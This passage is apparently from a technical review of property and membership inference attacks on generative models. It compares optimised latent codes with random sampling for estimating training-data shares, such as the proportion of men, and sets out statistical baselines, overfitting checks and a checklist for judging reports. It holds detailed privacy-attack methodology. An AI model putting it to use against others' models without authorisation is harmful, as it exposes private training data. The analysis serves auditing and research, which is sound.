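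Another option is to choose the starting point deliberately. Struppek and colleagues usually draw 2,000 random codes and tune only the 200 whose faces the classifier scores highest for the target person. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) used the same selection but drew 5,000 codes for one of its two face datasets. After tuning, Struppek and colleagues apply random crops to the faces and keep the 50 whose scores stay highest. They measured the contribution of each part of the method by removing it and checking how often an independent classifier recognised the right person.

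| Version of the attack | Faces recognised as the right person |
|---|---|
| Complete | 93.95% |
| Without selecting the starts | 90.25% |
| Without selecting the final faces | 80.46% |
| With cross-entropy loss | 76.02% |

Selecting the starting points added less than 4 percentage points, while the loss function added 18. Struppek and colleagues designed this loss to keep gradients strong at high scores, and the choice of starting point matters less when the search can move away from a poor one.

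Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, improved the same attack further without changing how it samples the starts. They replaced the loss again and made the initial step size ten times larger. On one face dataset, this increased the measured leakage by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. Against a defence called NegLS, the share of faces recognised as the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Most of the protection NegLS had seemed to offer came from the search failing. Its developers had tested it against other losses, step sizes and ways of sampling the starts, but not against cross-entropy combined with a larger step.

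Restarts would not have exposed this problem, because a step size that is too small can spoil every run in the same way. All five T2 runs could have this fault. An owner who tests a generator with tuned codes and gets a poor estimate therefore can't conclude that the share is safe. Counting random outputs is a useful check because it involves no search that could fail.

### A procedure for checking stability

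The following steps use 100 shadows, 20 at each of five shares, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

1. Set aside four shadows at each share and tune only on the other 80. If there are enough auxiliary data, train the 20 held-out shadows on separate images, because overlapping training sets can make the codes seem to transfer better than they do.
2. Draw at least five starts from the prior, each with its own 100 independent codes.
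3. Tune from each start with at least two step sizes. Every few steps, record the error on the tuning shadows, the error on the held-out shadows and the lengths of the codes.
4. From each run, keep the version with the lowest held-out error. Treat the untuned start as one of the versions.
5. Choose the set with the lowest held-out error, unless the differences are too small to matter.
6. For each held-out shadow, report how much the estimate varies between starts, as well as the average error over all 20.

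If the untuned start has the lowest held-out error in step 4, tuning has not helped, even if the error on the tuning shadows is low.

Small differences in step 5 are mostly noise. If the errors on single shadows have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average absolute error over 20 shadows is about 4 points, with an uncertainty of about 0.7. A gap of less than a point between two starts is then a poor reason to prefer either. The winning set's held-out error is also slightly too low, because the investigator chose the set for its low error. Testing the set on a few more shadows, not used in making the choice, would give a fairer estimate.

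Step 6 is useful even to an investigator with only one target, because the held-out shadows can replace the target in this step without using any of its queries. Sending all five sets to the target would measure the spread directly, but it would take 500 queries, which is enough to estimate the share by counting random outputs instead.

About 95% of Gaussian codes with 100 numbers have lengths between 8.6 and 11.4. With 200 numbers, as on T5, the range is 12.8 to 15.5. The standard PGGAN design first rescales every code to a fixed length, so drift in length should do no harm on T2 and T3. For a uniform prior, the investigator should check whether many of the code's numbers are ending up at the limits of the allowed range, as they did for Lipton and Tripathi.

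Checking the whole set is more sensitive than checking each code separately. A T1 set contains 10,000 numbers, and in a random set the average of their squares is 1, give or take 0.014. An average above 1.03 therefore suggests that the set has drifted, even if every code passes on its own.

Bora and colleagues' penalty limits the drift but pulls the codes towards zero. Almost no 100-number code drawn from the prior lies near zero, even though the prior is densest there, so too strong a penalty makes the codes unnaturally short. Rescaling each code to its starting length after every step avoids both the drift and the shortening.

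### Separating the effect of the start from shared bias

Suppose four held-out shadows, A to D, each had 70% men in their training data. The investigator has tuned code sets from five starts and estimated the share of men for each shadow.

| Start | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 64% | 59% | 65% | 62% |
| 2 | 67% | 61% | 66% | 62% | 64% |
| 3 | 62% | 68% | 61% | 65% | 64% |
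| 4 | 68% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 66% |
| 5 | 63% | 67% | 62% | 64% | 64% |
| Average | 64% | 65% | 63% | 64% | 64% |

The standard deviation between starts is typically 2.8 points for a single shadow. Averaging over four shadows halves this to 1.4 points in the last column. Reporting only that column would make the method look more stable than it is for someone with one target.

The overall average is 6 points too low. The mean squared error of the 20 estimates is 42.9, which splits into three parts:

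42.9 = 36.0 (shared bias) + 0.5 (differences between shadows) + 6.4 (differences between starts)

Averaging the five estimates for each shadow removes only the variance between starts, which is 6.4. This lowers the root-mean-square error from 6.5 to 6.0 points but requires five times as many queries. The same reasoning applies to the published T2 averages for targets with 70% men, where the squared bias is about 34 and the variance between starts is less than 1.

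The investigator can correct the bias, but not by adding 6 points to every estimate, because the bias may be different at other shares. Suppose the held-out shadows with 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% men give average estimates of 36, 43, 50, 57 and 64%. The estimate then rises by only 7 points for every 10 points of true share, so

true share = 50 + (estimate − 50)/0.7

The correction changes an estimate of 64% to 70%. It reduces the root-mean-square error of a single estimate from 6.5 to 3.8 points, even though dividing by 0.7 magnifies the remaining variation. Restarts are now much more useful. Averaging the five estimates for each shadow before correcting them reduces the error to 1.0 point.

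These figures are optimistic because the correction and the test use the same shadows. The correction also assumes that the target has the same bias as the shadows, which is reasonable in Zhou and colleagues' experiments because their targets and shadows share a design and a data source. An investigator studying someone else's generator would have to check this assumption, for instance by comparing the corrected estimate with a count of random outputs.

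## Testing whether optimised codes beat random ones

Counting random outputs is a useful check on an optimised estimate and also the main alternative to it. Optimised codes are worth using only if they give a better estimate than the same number of random codes.

### Errors by number of codes

Zhou and colleagues tested optimised sets of different sizes on the 40 targets in each task. The table gives the average absolute errors they state, in percentage points. A dash marks a result they plot without stating a number. The last two rows are for comparison.

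| | 25 codes | 100 codes | 200 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (men, celebrity faces) | 12.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| T2 (men, Asian faces) | 8.7 | 7.2 | – |
| T3 (ages 18–20) | 14.9 | 10.1 | – |
| T4 (handwritten 0s) | 7.7 or 8.2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| T5 (high earners) | 9.8 | 4.5 | – |
| Always answering 50% | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Ideal random sampling | 7.6 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

The reported result for T4 with 25 codes is 7.7 points in one place and 8.2 in another, without explanation. If the two figures come from separate runs, differences of half a point between methods mean little.

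Any method that extracts information from the generator should beat the constant guess of 50%.

Ideal random sampling means random codes, a perfect classifier and a generator that reproduces its training share exactly, so that only sampling error remains. With 25 codes, the standard deviation is 9.2 points at true shares of 30% and 70%, 9.8 at 40% and 60%, and 10 at 50%. The average is 9.58, and the average absolute error is 0.798 times that:

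0.798 × 9.58 = 7.6 points

Four times as many codes halve this to 3.8.

None of the optimised sets beats ideal sampling with the same number of codes, although T4 comes close at 25. T1 and T3 do worse than the constant guess at 25 codes, and T1 does so again at 200. At 100 codes, both beat it by only about 2 points. An average error of 10 points over 40 targets has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so these leads could be due to chance.

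Researchers have overlooked simple baselines like this before. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that, in several test datasets, simple methods that never query the model could reliably distinguish the supposed training items from the others. Published attacks could therefore score well on these datasets without extracting any information from the model.

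Suri and Evans measure leakage by how many records an investigator would have to draw from the training distribution to learn as much. The errors here can be converted into direct draws from the training set in a similar way. An average error of e points matches ideal sampling with (38.2/e)² draws, so a hundred optimised codes are about as informative as 15 draws on T1, 28 on T2, 14 on T3, 61 on T4 and 72 on T5.

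Zhou and colleagues also argue that the optimised method is more stable because its error changes less with the number of outputs. However, their curves for optimised codes start at 25 outputs and average all 40 targets, whereas those for random codes start at four outputs and average eight targets each. Over the same range, error changes by a similar amount for both methods. From 25 to 200 codes, the optimised error on T4 falls from 8.2 to 3.6 points, and ideal sampling error falls from 7.6 to 2.7.

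### The head-to-head test

Zhou and colleagues also compared the two methods directly. For each target and number of outputs, they made one estimate with optimised codes and 80 with fresh random codes. They counted how often the optimised estimate was closer to the true share. With 40 targets, this gives 3,200 comparisons for each task and number of outputs.

On T2, T3 and T4, but not T1, the optimised codes beat random ones more often than not when there were fewer than about 150 outputs. With more outputs, random sampling won increasingly often. Zhou and colleagues put the limit at around 150 when they discuss this test, but at 100 to 125 in their introduction. Their published plot leaves out T5.

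The 3,200 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The 80 repeats average out the luck of the random draws, but each target has only one optimised estimate. If optimised codes were no better than random ones, that estimate would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 80. The win rate for one target would then be uniform between 0 and 100%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Averaged over 40 targets, the standard deviation is

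29/√40 = 4.6 points

A win rate between about 41% and 59% is therefore consistent with no difference. The true range is probably wider, because all 40 targets received the same optimised set and their training sets overlap.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend accepting one method as better than another only if its probability of winning a single run exceeds a threshold set above one half.

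### How optimised codes can win despite larger errors

Optimised codes can beat random codes and still do worse than ideal sampling, because random codes also fall short of ideal sampling. Both kinds of code go through the same imperfect generator and classifier, and a plain count does not correct for the errors of either model.

Suppose the classifier recognises every woman but labels a tenth of the men as women. If a faithful generator produces 70% men, estimates from 100 random codes will average 63%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. An optimised set that is off by 5 points would be less accurate than ideal sampling, which has an average error of 3.7 points at this share, but it would still be closer to the true share than the random estimate about 67% of the time.

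This advantage disappears if the investigator corrects the random estimate too. Dividing it by 0.9 brings its average back to 70% and raises its standard deviation to 5.4 points. The same optimised set beats this corrected estimate only 35% of the time. Tuning can correct for classifier errors, but the random method in Zhou and colleagues' test did not, so a win may show only that correcting for those errors helps.

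A method can also be more accurate in most comparisons but much less accurate in the rest. Suppose an optimised set of 100 codes is wrong by 1.5 points on three-quarters of the targets and by 15 points on the others. Its average error is 4.9 points, the same as on T4, compared with 3.8 for ideal sampling. Yet it would beat ideal sampling in about 57% of comparisons. An investigator with only one target might reasonably prefer ideal sampling because it is never 15 points off.

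Finally, the optimised codes may benefit from information about the range of possible shares. The shadows and targets all had between 30% and 70% men (or whatever the property was). Pulling a noisy estimate towards the middle of the range reduces its average error. The random count does not use this information, but it easily could. With 25 random codes, moving each estimate about a third of the way towards 50% reduces the average ideal error from 7.6 to 6.4 points. The adjusted estimates would win about 55% of comparisons with unadjusted ones. With 100 codes, the best adjustment is much smaller and wins only about 52%.

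A bias towards middle values could therefore explain part of the published pattern, in which optimised codes do best when there are few of them. Even the constant guess would beat 25 ideal random codes in about a third of comparisons, mostly on targets whose true share is 50%.

### Estimating the error of real random codes

The fairest comparison is with the average error that random codes would have on the same targets. Zhou and colleagues state this error for 20,000 random codes on T1, T3 and T5. Almost none of it comes from sampling, so it is a good estimate of the error that remains however many outputs the investigator collects. Call this remaining error b, and let σ be the standard deviation from sampling. If b is the same size for every target, the average absolute error is

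0.798σ · e^(−b²/2σ²) + b · [1 − 2Φ(−b/σ)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x. For T1 with 100 codes, b is 2.4 and σ averages 4.8, which gives 4.3 points.

| Task | 25 random codes (calculated) | 25 optimised codes | 100 random codes (calculated) | 100 optimised codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 7.9 | 12.5 | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| T3 | 11.3 | 14.9 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| T5 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

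By this calculation, 25 optimised codes did worse than 25 random ones on all three tasks. With 100 of each, the optimised codes did much worse on T1 and about the same on the other two. If b varies between targets, the errors from random codes would be somewhat larger. On T3, they could be about 12 points with 25 codes and 10.5 with 100, which would give the optimised codes a slight lead at 100.

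Zhou and colleagues do not give the corresponding figure for T4, but they say its results with 20,000 random codes were about as good as T1's. If b is also 2.4 points for T4, random codes would have errors of 7.9 points at 25 codes, 4.3 at 100 and 3.4 at 200. The optimised codes had errors of 7.7 or 8.2 points at 25 codes, 4.9 at 100 and 3.6 at 200. The simplest explanation is that the tuning had little effect on how the codes behaved on the T4 targets.

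T2 is harder to judge. b would have to be about 5 points with 25 codes, and 7 with 100, for optimised codes just to match random ones on average. The only relevant number is an error of 3.7 points with 1,024 random codes, for targets with 50% men. Errors were larger for targets with 70% men, so a b of 5 points is plausible and 7 is less so.

These calculations suggest that the head-to-head wins on T3 and T4 came from small or uneven differences, not from a large gain in accuracy. They can't replace a direct comparison of average errors, which Zhou and colleagues could have made from the same data.

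### Overfitting

Tuning 100 codes means fitting 10,000 numbers on T1, and 51,200 on T2 and T3, to 100 shadow models with only five distinct shares.

When the numbers in the codes change slightly, each shadow's mean score changes by approximately a weighted sum of those changes. Matching all 100 known shares therefore means solving 100 linear equations with 10,000 unknowns. Unless some of the equations conflict, there are infinitely many solutions. The same would be true if someone had randomly shuffled the shares among the shadows, so that they no longer described the shadows' training sets.

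One simple test is to shuffle the known shares, tune a new set of codes and compare the final loss with that of the original set. If the loss falls about as far with shuffled shares, a low loss on the tuning shadows is not evidence that the codes capture anything about the property.

The T1 result looks like overfitting. Increasing the number of random codes from 100 to 200 should reduce the error from 4.3 to 3.4 points, by the calculation above. With optimised codes, the error rose from 9.8 to 12.6. Its interquartile range also grew to about 15 points, whereas sampling alone would give about 3. An incomplete search cannot easily explain this, because codes that had hardly moved would still behave like random ones. The optimisation must have made the codes worse for the targets.

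More inputs do not always have this effect. In Kahana and colleagues' tests, directly optimised inputs did worse than random ones on one task, but accuracy on that task still rose from 0.686 with 16 optimised inputs to 0.808 with 128. The classifier they trained to interpret the outputs could learn to ignore unhelpful inputs. Zhou and colleagues give every output the same weight, so a bad input always affects the estimate.

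The number of adjustable values can't be the whole explanation either. T4 has the same number per code as T1, and its error kept falling up to 200 codes. T2 has five times as many, but its error at 100 codes was lower than T1's. The type of generator, the step size or codes drifting away from the prior may also have contributed. Errors on held-out shadows would help separate these causes, but Zhou and colleagues do not report any.

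Overfitting can also pull estimates towards the middle of the range. If the codes respond to quirks specific to the shadows, the outputs will carry less information about a new target's share. The estimates then tend to cluster around the average of the shadows' shares, here 50%. The T2 averages are consistent with a mild pull of this kind. They are 48.4% for targets with 50% men and between 63.2% and 65.2% for targets with 70%, so the estimate rises by about 16 points when the true share rises by 20.

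Classifier errors also flatten the estimates. A classifier with 95% accuracy on a balanced test set would reduce the 20-point rise to 18 points. The remaining 2 points are within the sampling error of averages over eight targets, so the pull may not be real.

An investigator can use the shadows with much less risk of overfitting by leaving the codes random and correcting the final estimate. This takes three steps:

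1. Draw one set of random codes and run it through every shadow.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the known share from the estimated share.
3. Send the same codes to the target and use the line to correct the estimate.

The line has only two parameters, slope and intercept, so 100 shadows are plenty to fit it. If the remaining error on T3 came entirely from a classifier with 80% accuracy, the corrected estimate from 100 random codes would have an average error of about 6.5 points, compared with 10.1 for the optimised codes. This corrected estimate is the most important baseline for optimised codes to beat, because it uses the same shadows and the same number of queries.

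### Better random codes without shadows

Optimised codes might also outperform random ones simply because they cover the latent space more evenly than independent random draws. An investigator can get this benefit without training any shadow models.

One way to reduce the sampling error of random codes is to use antithetic pairs, matching each code z with −z. Both follow the same Gaussian prior, but they often produce opposite outputs, so their errors partly cancel. *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for the same total number of codes, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the measurements on the two outputs of a pair.

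Take the earlier example in which a generator produces a man whenever one number in the code falls below a threshold. If the share of men p is at most 50%, then

ρ = −p/(1 − p)

At a share of 30%, ρ is −0.43, and the standard deviation with 100 codes falls from 4.6 to 3.5 points. At 50%, each pair contains exactly one man, so the error disappears. Over the five shares in the experiments, the average absolute error would fall from 3.8 to 2.0 points.

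In real generators, the gain from antithetic codes depends on what is being measured. Jia and colleagues tested diffusion models and two other kinds of generator, but not GANs. For estimating the average brightness of generated celebrity faces, antithetic codes were as precise as 47 times as many independent codes. The gains were small for scores of perceptual quality and of how well an image matches its text prompt, which neural networks compute in a highly non-linear way. Estimating the share of images in a category also relies on a non-linear classifier, so the gain may be closer to these small ones.

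The idea also extends from pairs to groups of K codes. The investigator draws K codes, subtracts their average from each and multiplies the results by √(K/(K − 1)), so that each code still follows the prior. With K = 100, this is the centring described earlier plus a small correction to the codes' length.

Another option is a Sobol sequence, a list of points designed to fill a space evenly. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) converted such points into Gaussian codes and used them to measure the image quality of GANs. They repeated each measurement 50 times with 50,000 images. For a DCGAN trained on celebrity faces, the Sobol codes reduced the standard deviation of the FID by 24%, the same reduction as using 1.74 times as many random codes. For a PGGAN, the equivalent factor was only 1.03. Because these results are for an image-quality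 score and many more codes, they are only a rough guide to how much Sobol codes would reduce the variation in a share estimated from 100 codes.

All of these codes should come from the full prior, without truncation. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) found that a StyleGAN2 variant reproduced the racial make-up of its training faces when given ordinary random codes, but that truncation increased the proportion of white faces. Optimised codes could therefore beat truncated random ones only because truncation had distorted the proportions.

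### What the saved queries are worth

Zhou and colleagues point out that fewer queries attract less attention and save money if the investigator has to pay for each output. This saving must be weighed against the cost of 100 shadow generators, which is roughly $120 to $5,700 under the earlier assumptions.

Optimisation may not save any outputs if codes are judged by average error, since 100 random codes do about as well as 100 optimised ones on T5 and much better on T1. But if 100 optimised codes were as good as 500 random ones, optimisation would save 400 outputs per target. The figure of 500 is the number at which Hu and Pang found that estimates for diffusion models became stable.

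| | Shadows cost $120 | Shadows cost $5,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per target at one cent per output | $4 | $4 |
| Targets needed to recover the cost | 30 | 1,425 |
| Price per output at which one target is enough | $0.30 | $14.25 |

Even on this generous assumption, an investigator with a single target would recover the cost only if outputs were unusually expensive. The calculation also omits the labelled auxiliary data and the work of tuning the codes. An investigator who already has suitable shadow models, perhaps from an earlier audit, avoids most of the cost, but could also use those models to correct a count based on random codes.

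An investigator might care more about staying unnoticed than about the fees, but 500 requests may not look suspicious on a service that normally handles thousands, and they can be spread over time. The case for optimisation is strongest when the owner sets a hard limit of around 100 outputs. Antithetic and corrected random codes also work within that limit, so optimised codes would have to beat them too.

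Elsewhere in property inference, methods that need more computation have not performed well enough to justify it. Suri and Evans found that attacks that needed little computation were often as effective against classifiers as ones that trained a meta-classifier on many shadow models.

### A checklist for judging a report

A report that optimised codes work better than random ones should meet the following conditions.

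1. **Equal query counts.** Both methods send the same number of codes to each target. The report also gives the random result for the largest number of outputs the investigator could realistically obtain, because that is the real alternative.
2. **The same classifier correction.** If shadows with known shares help to correct the optimised estimate, they should also correct the random one. Both methods should average scores, or both should count labels.
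3. **Held-out shadows.** The report gives errors on generators that played no part in the tuning or in choosing the best set. Some of these should have shares between the ones used for tuning, such as 35% or 45%, because a set tuned on five shares may not work as well between them.
4. **A constant-guess baseline.** The report gives the error from always answering with the middle of the tested range. A plot of the estimates against the true shares is also useful: a slope near 1 means that the estimates follow the true share, and a slope near 0 means that they are little better than a constant guess.
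5. **Evenly spread or antithetic codes as a control.** If these do as well as the optimised codes, the shadows were unnecessary.
6. **The spread for individual targets.** The report shows the error for each target, and not only an average, over several runs with new starting codes and newly trained shadows each time. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the choice of training data caused more variation in their benchmarks than the random initial weights did, so changing only the starting codes, as in the five-start experiment on T2, is not enough.

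## Applying the method to diffusion and language models

Zhou and colleagues tuned latent codes only for GANs, but diffusion models also start from random numbers, so the same method could work for them. The analogy with language models is weaker because they take written prompts.

### Initial noise as the latent code

In a diffusion model, the initial noise, an array of Gaussian random numbers, serves as the latent code. Whether it determines the output depends on the sampler.

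A deterministic sampler, such as the ODE sampler in Hu and Pang's experiments, adds no randomness during sampling, so the prompt and the initial noise fully determine the image (*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, 2026). A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so the same initial noise gives a different image each time. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which tunes noise to suit a user's taste in images, therefore optimises only the initial noise when the sampler is deterministic. A stochastic sampler also requires tuning the noise at each step.

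With a stochastic sampler, the initial noise may have almost no influence on the image a diffusion model generates. The model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to training images. If that process removes all information about the original image, a sampler that reverses it accurately can turn the same initial noise into any image the model can produce. Optimising only the initial noise would then work no better than choosing it at random.

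Full latent-input access therefore requires a service that accepts the investigator's noise and samples deterministically. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Noise as a Probe* that the diffusers library accepts initial noise as an input. A service that accepts only a seed number gives less access, because the user can repeat a random draw but not choose its values.

A diffusion model's noise also has far more dimensions than a GAN's latent code. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (2025) gives the number as channels × height × width, multiplied by the number of sampling steps if the sampler is stochastic.

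| Generator | Numbers per code | Numbers in a set of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GAN on T1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| GAN on T2 and T3 | 512 | 51,200 |
| Diffusion model, 64 by 64 pixels, deterministic | 12,288 | 1.2 million |
| The same model, stochastic, 50 steps | 614,400 | 61 million |

With 100 shadows, the deterministic case has 12,288 adjustable numbers per shadow, compared with 100 on T1, so the risk of overfitting is higher. Some models reduce the count by denoising a compressed version of the image. Stable Diffusion, for example, starts a 512 by 512 image from 16,384 numbers.

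### Why tuned noise might transfer between models

GAN training does nothing to give a latent code the same meaning in two generators. Diffusion training does give noise a shared meaning, because it adds the noise directly to the pixels of the training images. The ideal denoising network depends only on the data and on how much noise each step adds, so two perfectly trained models of the same data would turn the same noise into the same image under a deterministic sampler.

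Real models come fairly close. Zhang and colleagues compared seven diffusion models that had different architectures and training procedures but were all trained on the same photographs. Even the least similar pair produced matching images from about 70% of noise arrays. When the training set is small for the network's size, models agree for a different reason. Each model reproduces its own training images, so two models with different small training sets need not agree at all.

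Zhang and colleagues did not compare training sets with different shares of men and women, which is the comparison that matters here. If one model's outputs are 30% male and another's are 70% male, at least 40% of noise arrays must give a woman in the first model and a man in the second.

A one-dimensional case shows how this could help. Under a deterministic sampler with small steps, paths never cross, because each point has only one way forward. Suppose an image were a single number, with men at the low end and women at the high end. The sampler would keep the starting points in order, so a model trained on 30% men would turn the lowest 30% of starting points into men, and a model trained on 70% men would do the same with the lowest 70%. This is the threshold example in which ten well-spaced codes recovered all three shares exactly. Real images have thousands of dimensions, so paths can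 pass around one another, and the argument is only suggestive.

If noise does keep its meaning, an investigator can benefit without tuning anything. One shadow with 50% men is enough:

1. Generate thousands of images from the shadow to measure its output share.
2. Run the same 100 random noise arrays through the shadow and the target.
3. Subtract the shadow's count from the target's, and add the difference to the shadow's measured share.

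Suppose the target produces 45% men and the only disagreements are the 5% of arrays that switch from a man to a woman. The standard deviation is then √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or 2.2 points, compared with 5.0 for 100 independent outputs. If another 10% of arrays switch at random, equally often in each direction, the standard deviation rises to 3.8 points. If 20% do so instead of 10%, it reaches 5.0 points, the same as for independent outputs.

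### The cost of tuning noise

To tune the noise by gradient descent, the investigator has to backpropagate through the whole sampling process. Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, write one deterministic step as

x_n = x_(n+1) − u(x_(n+1))/N

where N is the number of steps and u is the network's estimate of the direction to move in. The derivative of the final image with respect to the noise is a product of N such steps' derivatives. If each of 50 steps shrank the gradient by 10%, only 0.5% of it would reach the noise. If each step enlarged it by 10%, it would arrive 117 times too large.

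Diffusion models also require more computation. Sampling takes tens to hundreds of network calls, and ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values from all of them. With 100 latent codes, 100 shadow models and 50 sampling steps, one full tuning step would take 500,000 passes through a denoising network, compared with 10,000 passes through a generator for GANs.

Several techniques reduce this burden. *Unlocking Dataset Distillation with Diffusion Models* (2024) optimises a set of codes so that the resulting images can replace a much larger training set. It saves memory by discarding intermediate values and recomputing them when needed. It also computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the images before backpropagating to the codes. The same order would suit share inference, where codes affect one another's gradients only through the mean score. The investigator could compute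 that mean first and then backpropagate through one code at a time.

Dou and colleagues go further by keeping the derivative of only one sampling step, which cuts the computation by about 90%. Their tests include tuning the initial noise to match a given style. *CARINOX* (2025) avoids the long chain of sampling steps by using models that generate an image in a single step. In *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoid backpropagation altogether by perturbing the noise at random and moving it towards the perturbations that score well.

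For share inference, selection might be even simpler. An investigator could run thousands of random arrays through the shadow models once and keep 100 whose counts best match the known shares. Each array would still be a draw from the prior, and errors in the property classifier would be less likely to distort the search. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) warns that gradient ascent on a single scoring model can exploit that model's blind spots.

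None of these shortcuts reduces the compute needed to train the shadow models. Training 100 diffusion models from scratch would be a large project, but many owners start with a public model and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own data. An investigator who knows which public model was used can fine-tune shadow models from it with much less compute.

Nobody appears to have published a property inference method that optimises initial noise. For diffusion models, *QuanText* (September 2026) describes only estimates from generated samples, and the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) cites only Hu and Pang's attack. In *Property Existence Inference against Generative Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) considered tuning latent inputs and called it "not feasible" for all types of generator, partly because gradients through diffusion models require so much computation. The shortcuts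 above weaken that objection, so the method may be feasible, but it appears to be untested.

### Chosen noise in membership inference

The closest published work is *Noise as a Probe*, in which Lian and colleagues use initial noise to test whether a model's owner fine-tuned it on a particular image. The investigator sets the noise and the prompt, and receives only the finished image. There are two steps:

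1. Run a deterministic sampler backwards on the public base model, turning the candidate image into noise. This is called DDIM inversion.
2. Give that noise and the image's caption to the target. If the output is close enough to the candidate, conclude that the candidate was in the training set.

The method uses no gradient search or shadow models. It works because the noise added in training doesn't completely hide the images. At Stable Diffusion's noisiest step, the image keeps 6.8% of its original strength. Fine detail is lost, but broad features can survive. The average of 16,384 random numbers typically differs from zero by only 0.008, so a shift of 0.068 in all of them would stand out.

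Lian and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on four small image collections. The scores below run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect.

| Collection | Training images | Random noise | Noise from inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 416 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Text-to-image-2M | 500 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| MS-COCO | 2,500 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Flickr | 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The chosen noise extracts information that random noise misses. It also partly transfers between models, since the investigator prepares it on the base model and uses it on the fine-tuned one. When Lian and colleagues prepared the noise on SDXL-turbo, which has a very different architecture, the score was still 0.77. The captions mattered more, as using automatically generated captions instead of the real ones lowered the MS-COCO score from 0.90 to 0.64.

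These results are of little use for estimating shares, because membership tests rely on overfitting, which weakens as the training set grows. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues, 2025) reports that other membership tests scored up to 0.71 on a diffusion model trained on 46,000 sound clips, but between 0.49 and 0.55 on one trained on 29,500 hours of audio. An investigator could estimate a share by running Lian and colleagues' test on many photographs and comparing how many men and women it flags, but the collection would already have to contain much of the training set.

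### Properties of generated graphs

*Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* read properties directly from random outputs and averaged them over 1,000 graphs from each target model. These properties included density, the fraction of possible connections that exist. The experiments covered three kinds of diffusion model and six datasets of molecules, proteins, citations and social networks.

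The estimated average number of connections per node was off by at most 0.31, and the average density by at most 0.049. The paper reports relative errors below 7.5% and 18.8%, but those figures are for the dataset with the largest absolute errors. On other datasets, where the true values are smaller, the relative errors reach about 13% for connections and 37% for density. The error on connections varied widely with the type of model, never exceeding about 3% for EDP-GNN but ranging from 4% to 13% for Digress.

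The same procedure can estimate a whole distribution. The team divided the graphs in one social-network dataset into five density ranges and inferred the share of training graphs in each range to within 2.8 percentage points.

These experiments don't show whether the estimates would follow a change in the training set, because each dataset had only one true value. The training graphs were also a random 70% of each dataset, so averaging the remaining graphs, without querying the model, might have come just as close. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

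### Rare properties

Random sampling is weakest when very few training items have the property. If 0.1% of a generator's outputs have it, the chance that 1,000 of them include none is

0.999^1000 = 37%

If a feature appears in one of every 1,000 outputs, it takes about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 100,000 to estimate its share with a standard deviation of a tenth of that share. The classifier is an even bigger problem. With a specificity of 99%, it would produce about ten false positives for every real case.

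Optimised codes would need a different objective here. The fraction of positive labels among 100 outputs moves in steps of 1 percentage point, so it can't equal 0.1%. An investigator could instead choose codes that respond only to very small shares, and use shadow models to learn how the number of positive labels relates to the share. This would depend even more on the target model responding to each code as the shadow models do.

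Wang and colleagues ask an easier question: whether the training set contains any items with the property at all. Their property might be one person's face or one model of car. The investigator needs a few example images that have it, known as anchors, but not the ones the owner used. The test has three steps:

1. Train a network to turn images into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that images with the same property get similar embeddings.
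2. Compare each anchor with thousands of generated images and add up its highest similarities. Adjust for generated images that resemble almost everything.
3. Compare the total with a threshold set on shadow models, and conclude that the property is present if the total is higher.

Counting discards any output that doesn't clearly show the property, while similarity also uses partial matches, such as a generated car with the right headlights on the wrong body. Wang and colleagues tested six generators, including GANs and diffusion models, on each of three datasets, with 10,000 outputs from each face generator. The scores are on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

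| Dataset | Property | Similarity test | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Object class | 0.81–0.98 | 0.67–0.82 |
| CompCars | Car model | 0.95–0.97 | 0.66–0.87 |
| CelebA-HQ | Person | 0.62–0.64 | 0.53–0.59 |

The CompCars result is impressive because each car model made up at most 0.1% of its training set. The test is much less useful for telling whether a particular person's photographs were in a training set. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of people who were not in the set, it found only 2% to 4% of those who were. Using more anchors per person raised the overall score above 0.74.

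A test with a high score can still raise many false alarms when most candidates are absent. On ImageNet, the test found between 27% and 54% of the classes present at the same 1% threshold. If an investigator checked 1,000 classes, of which ten were present, a test with the 54% rate would find about five of them and wrongly flag about ten others.

Wang and colleagues also report a score of 0.75 for detecting artists' styles in Stable Diffusion's training data, but their choice of examples made detection easier. For styles in the training data, they chose artists whose style the model already imitated well. For absent styles, they used photographs that software had converted into oil paintings, so the test may partly have separated real paintings from converted photographs.

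The similarity test does not reduce the number of outputs needed. On CompCars, it worked best with about 15,000. It also does not estimate the share, so it can only supplement counting.

### Prompts instead of latent codes

A language model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Unlike a latent code, a prompt therefore doesn't normally fix the output, and can produce thousands of different texts.

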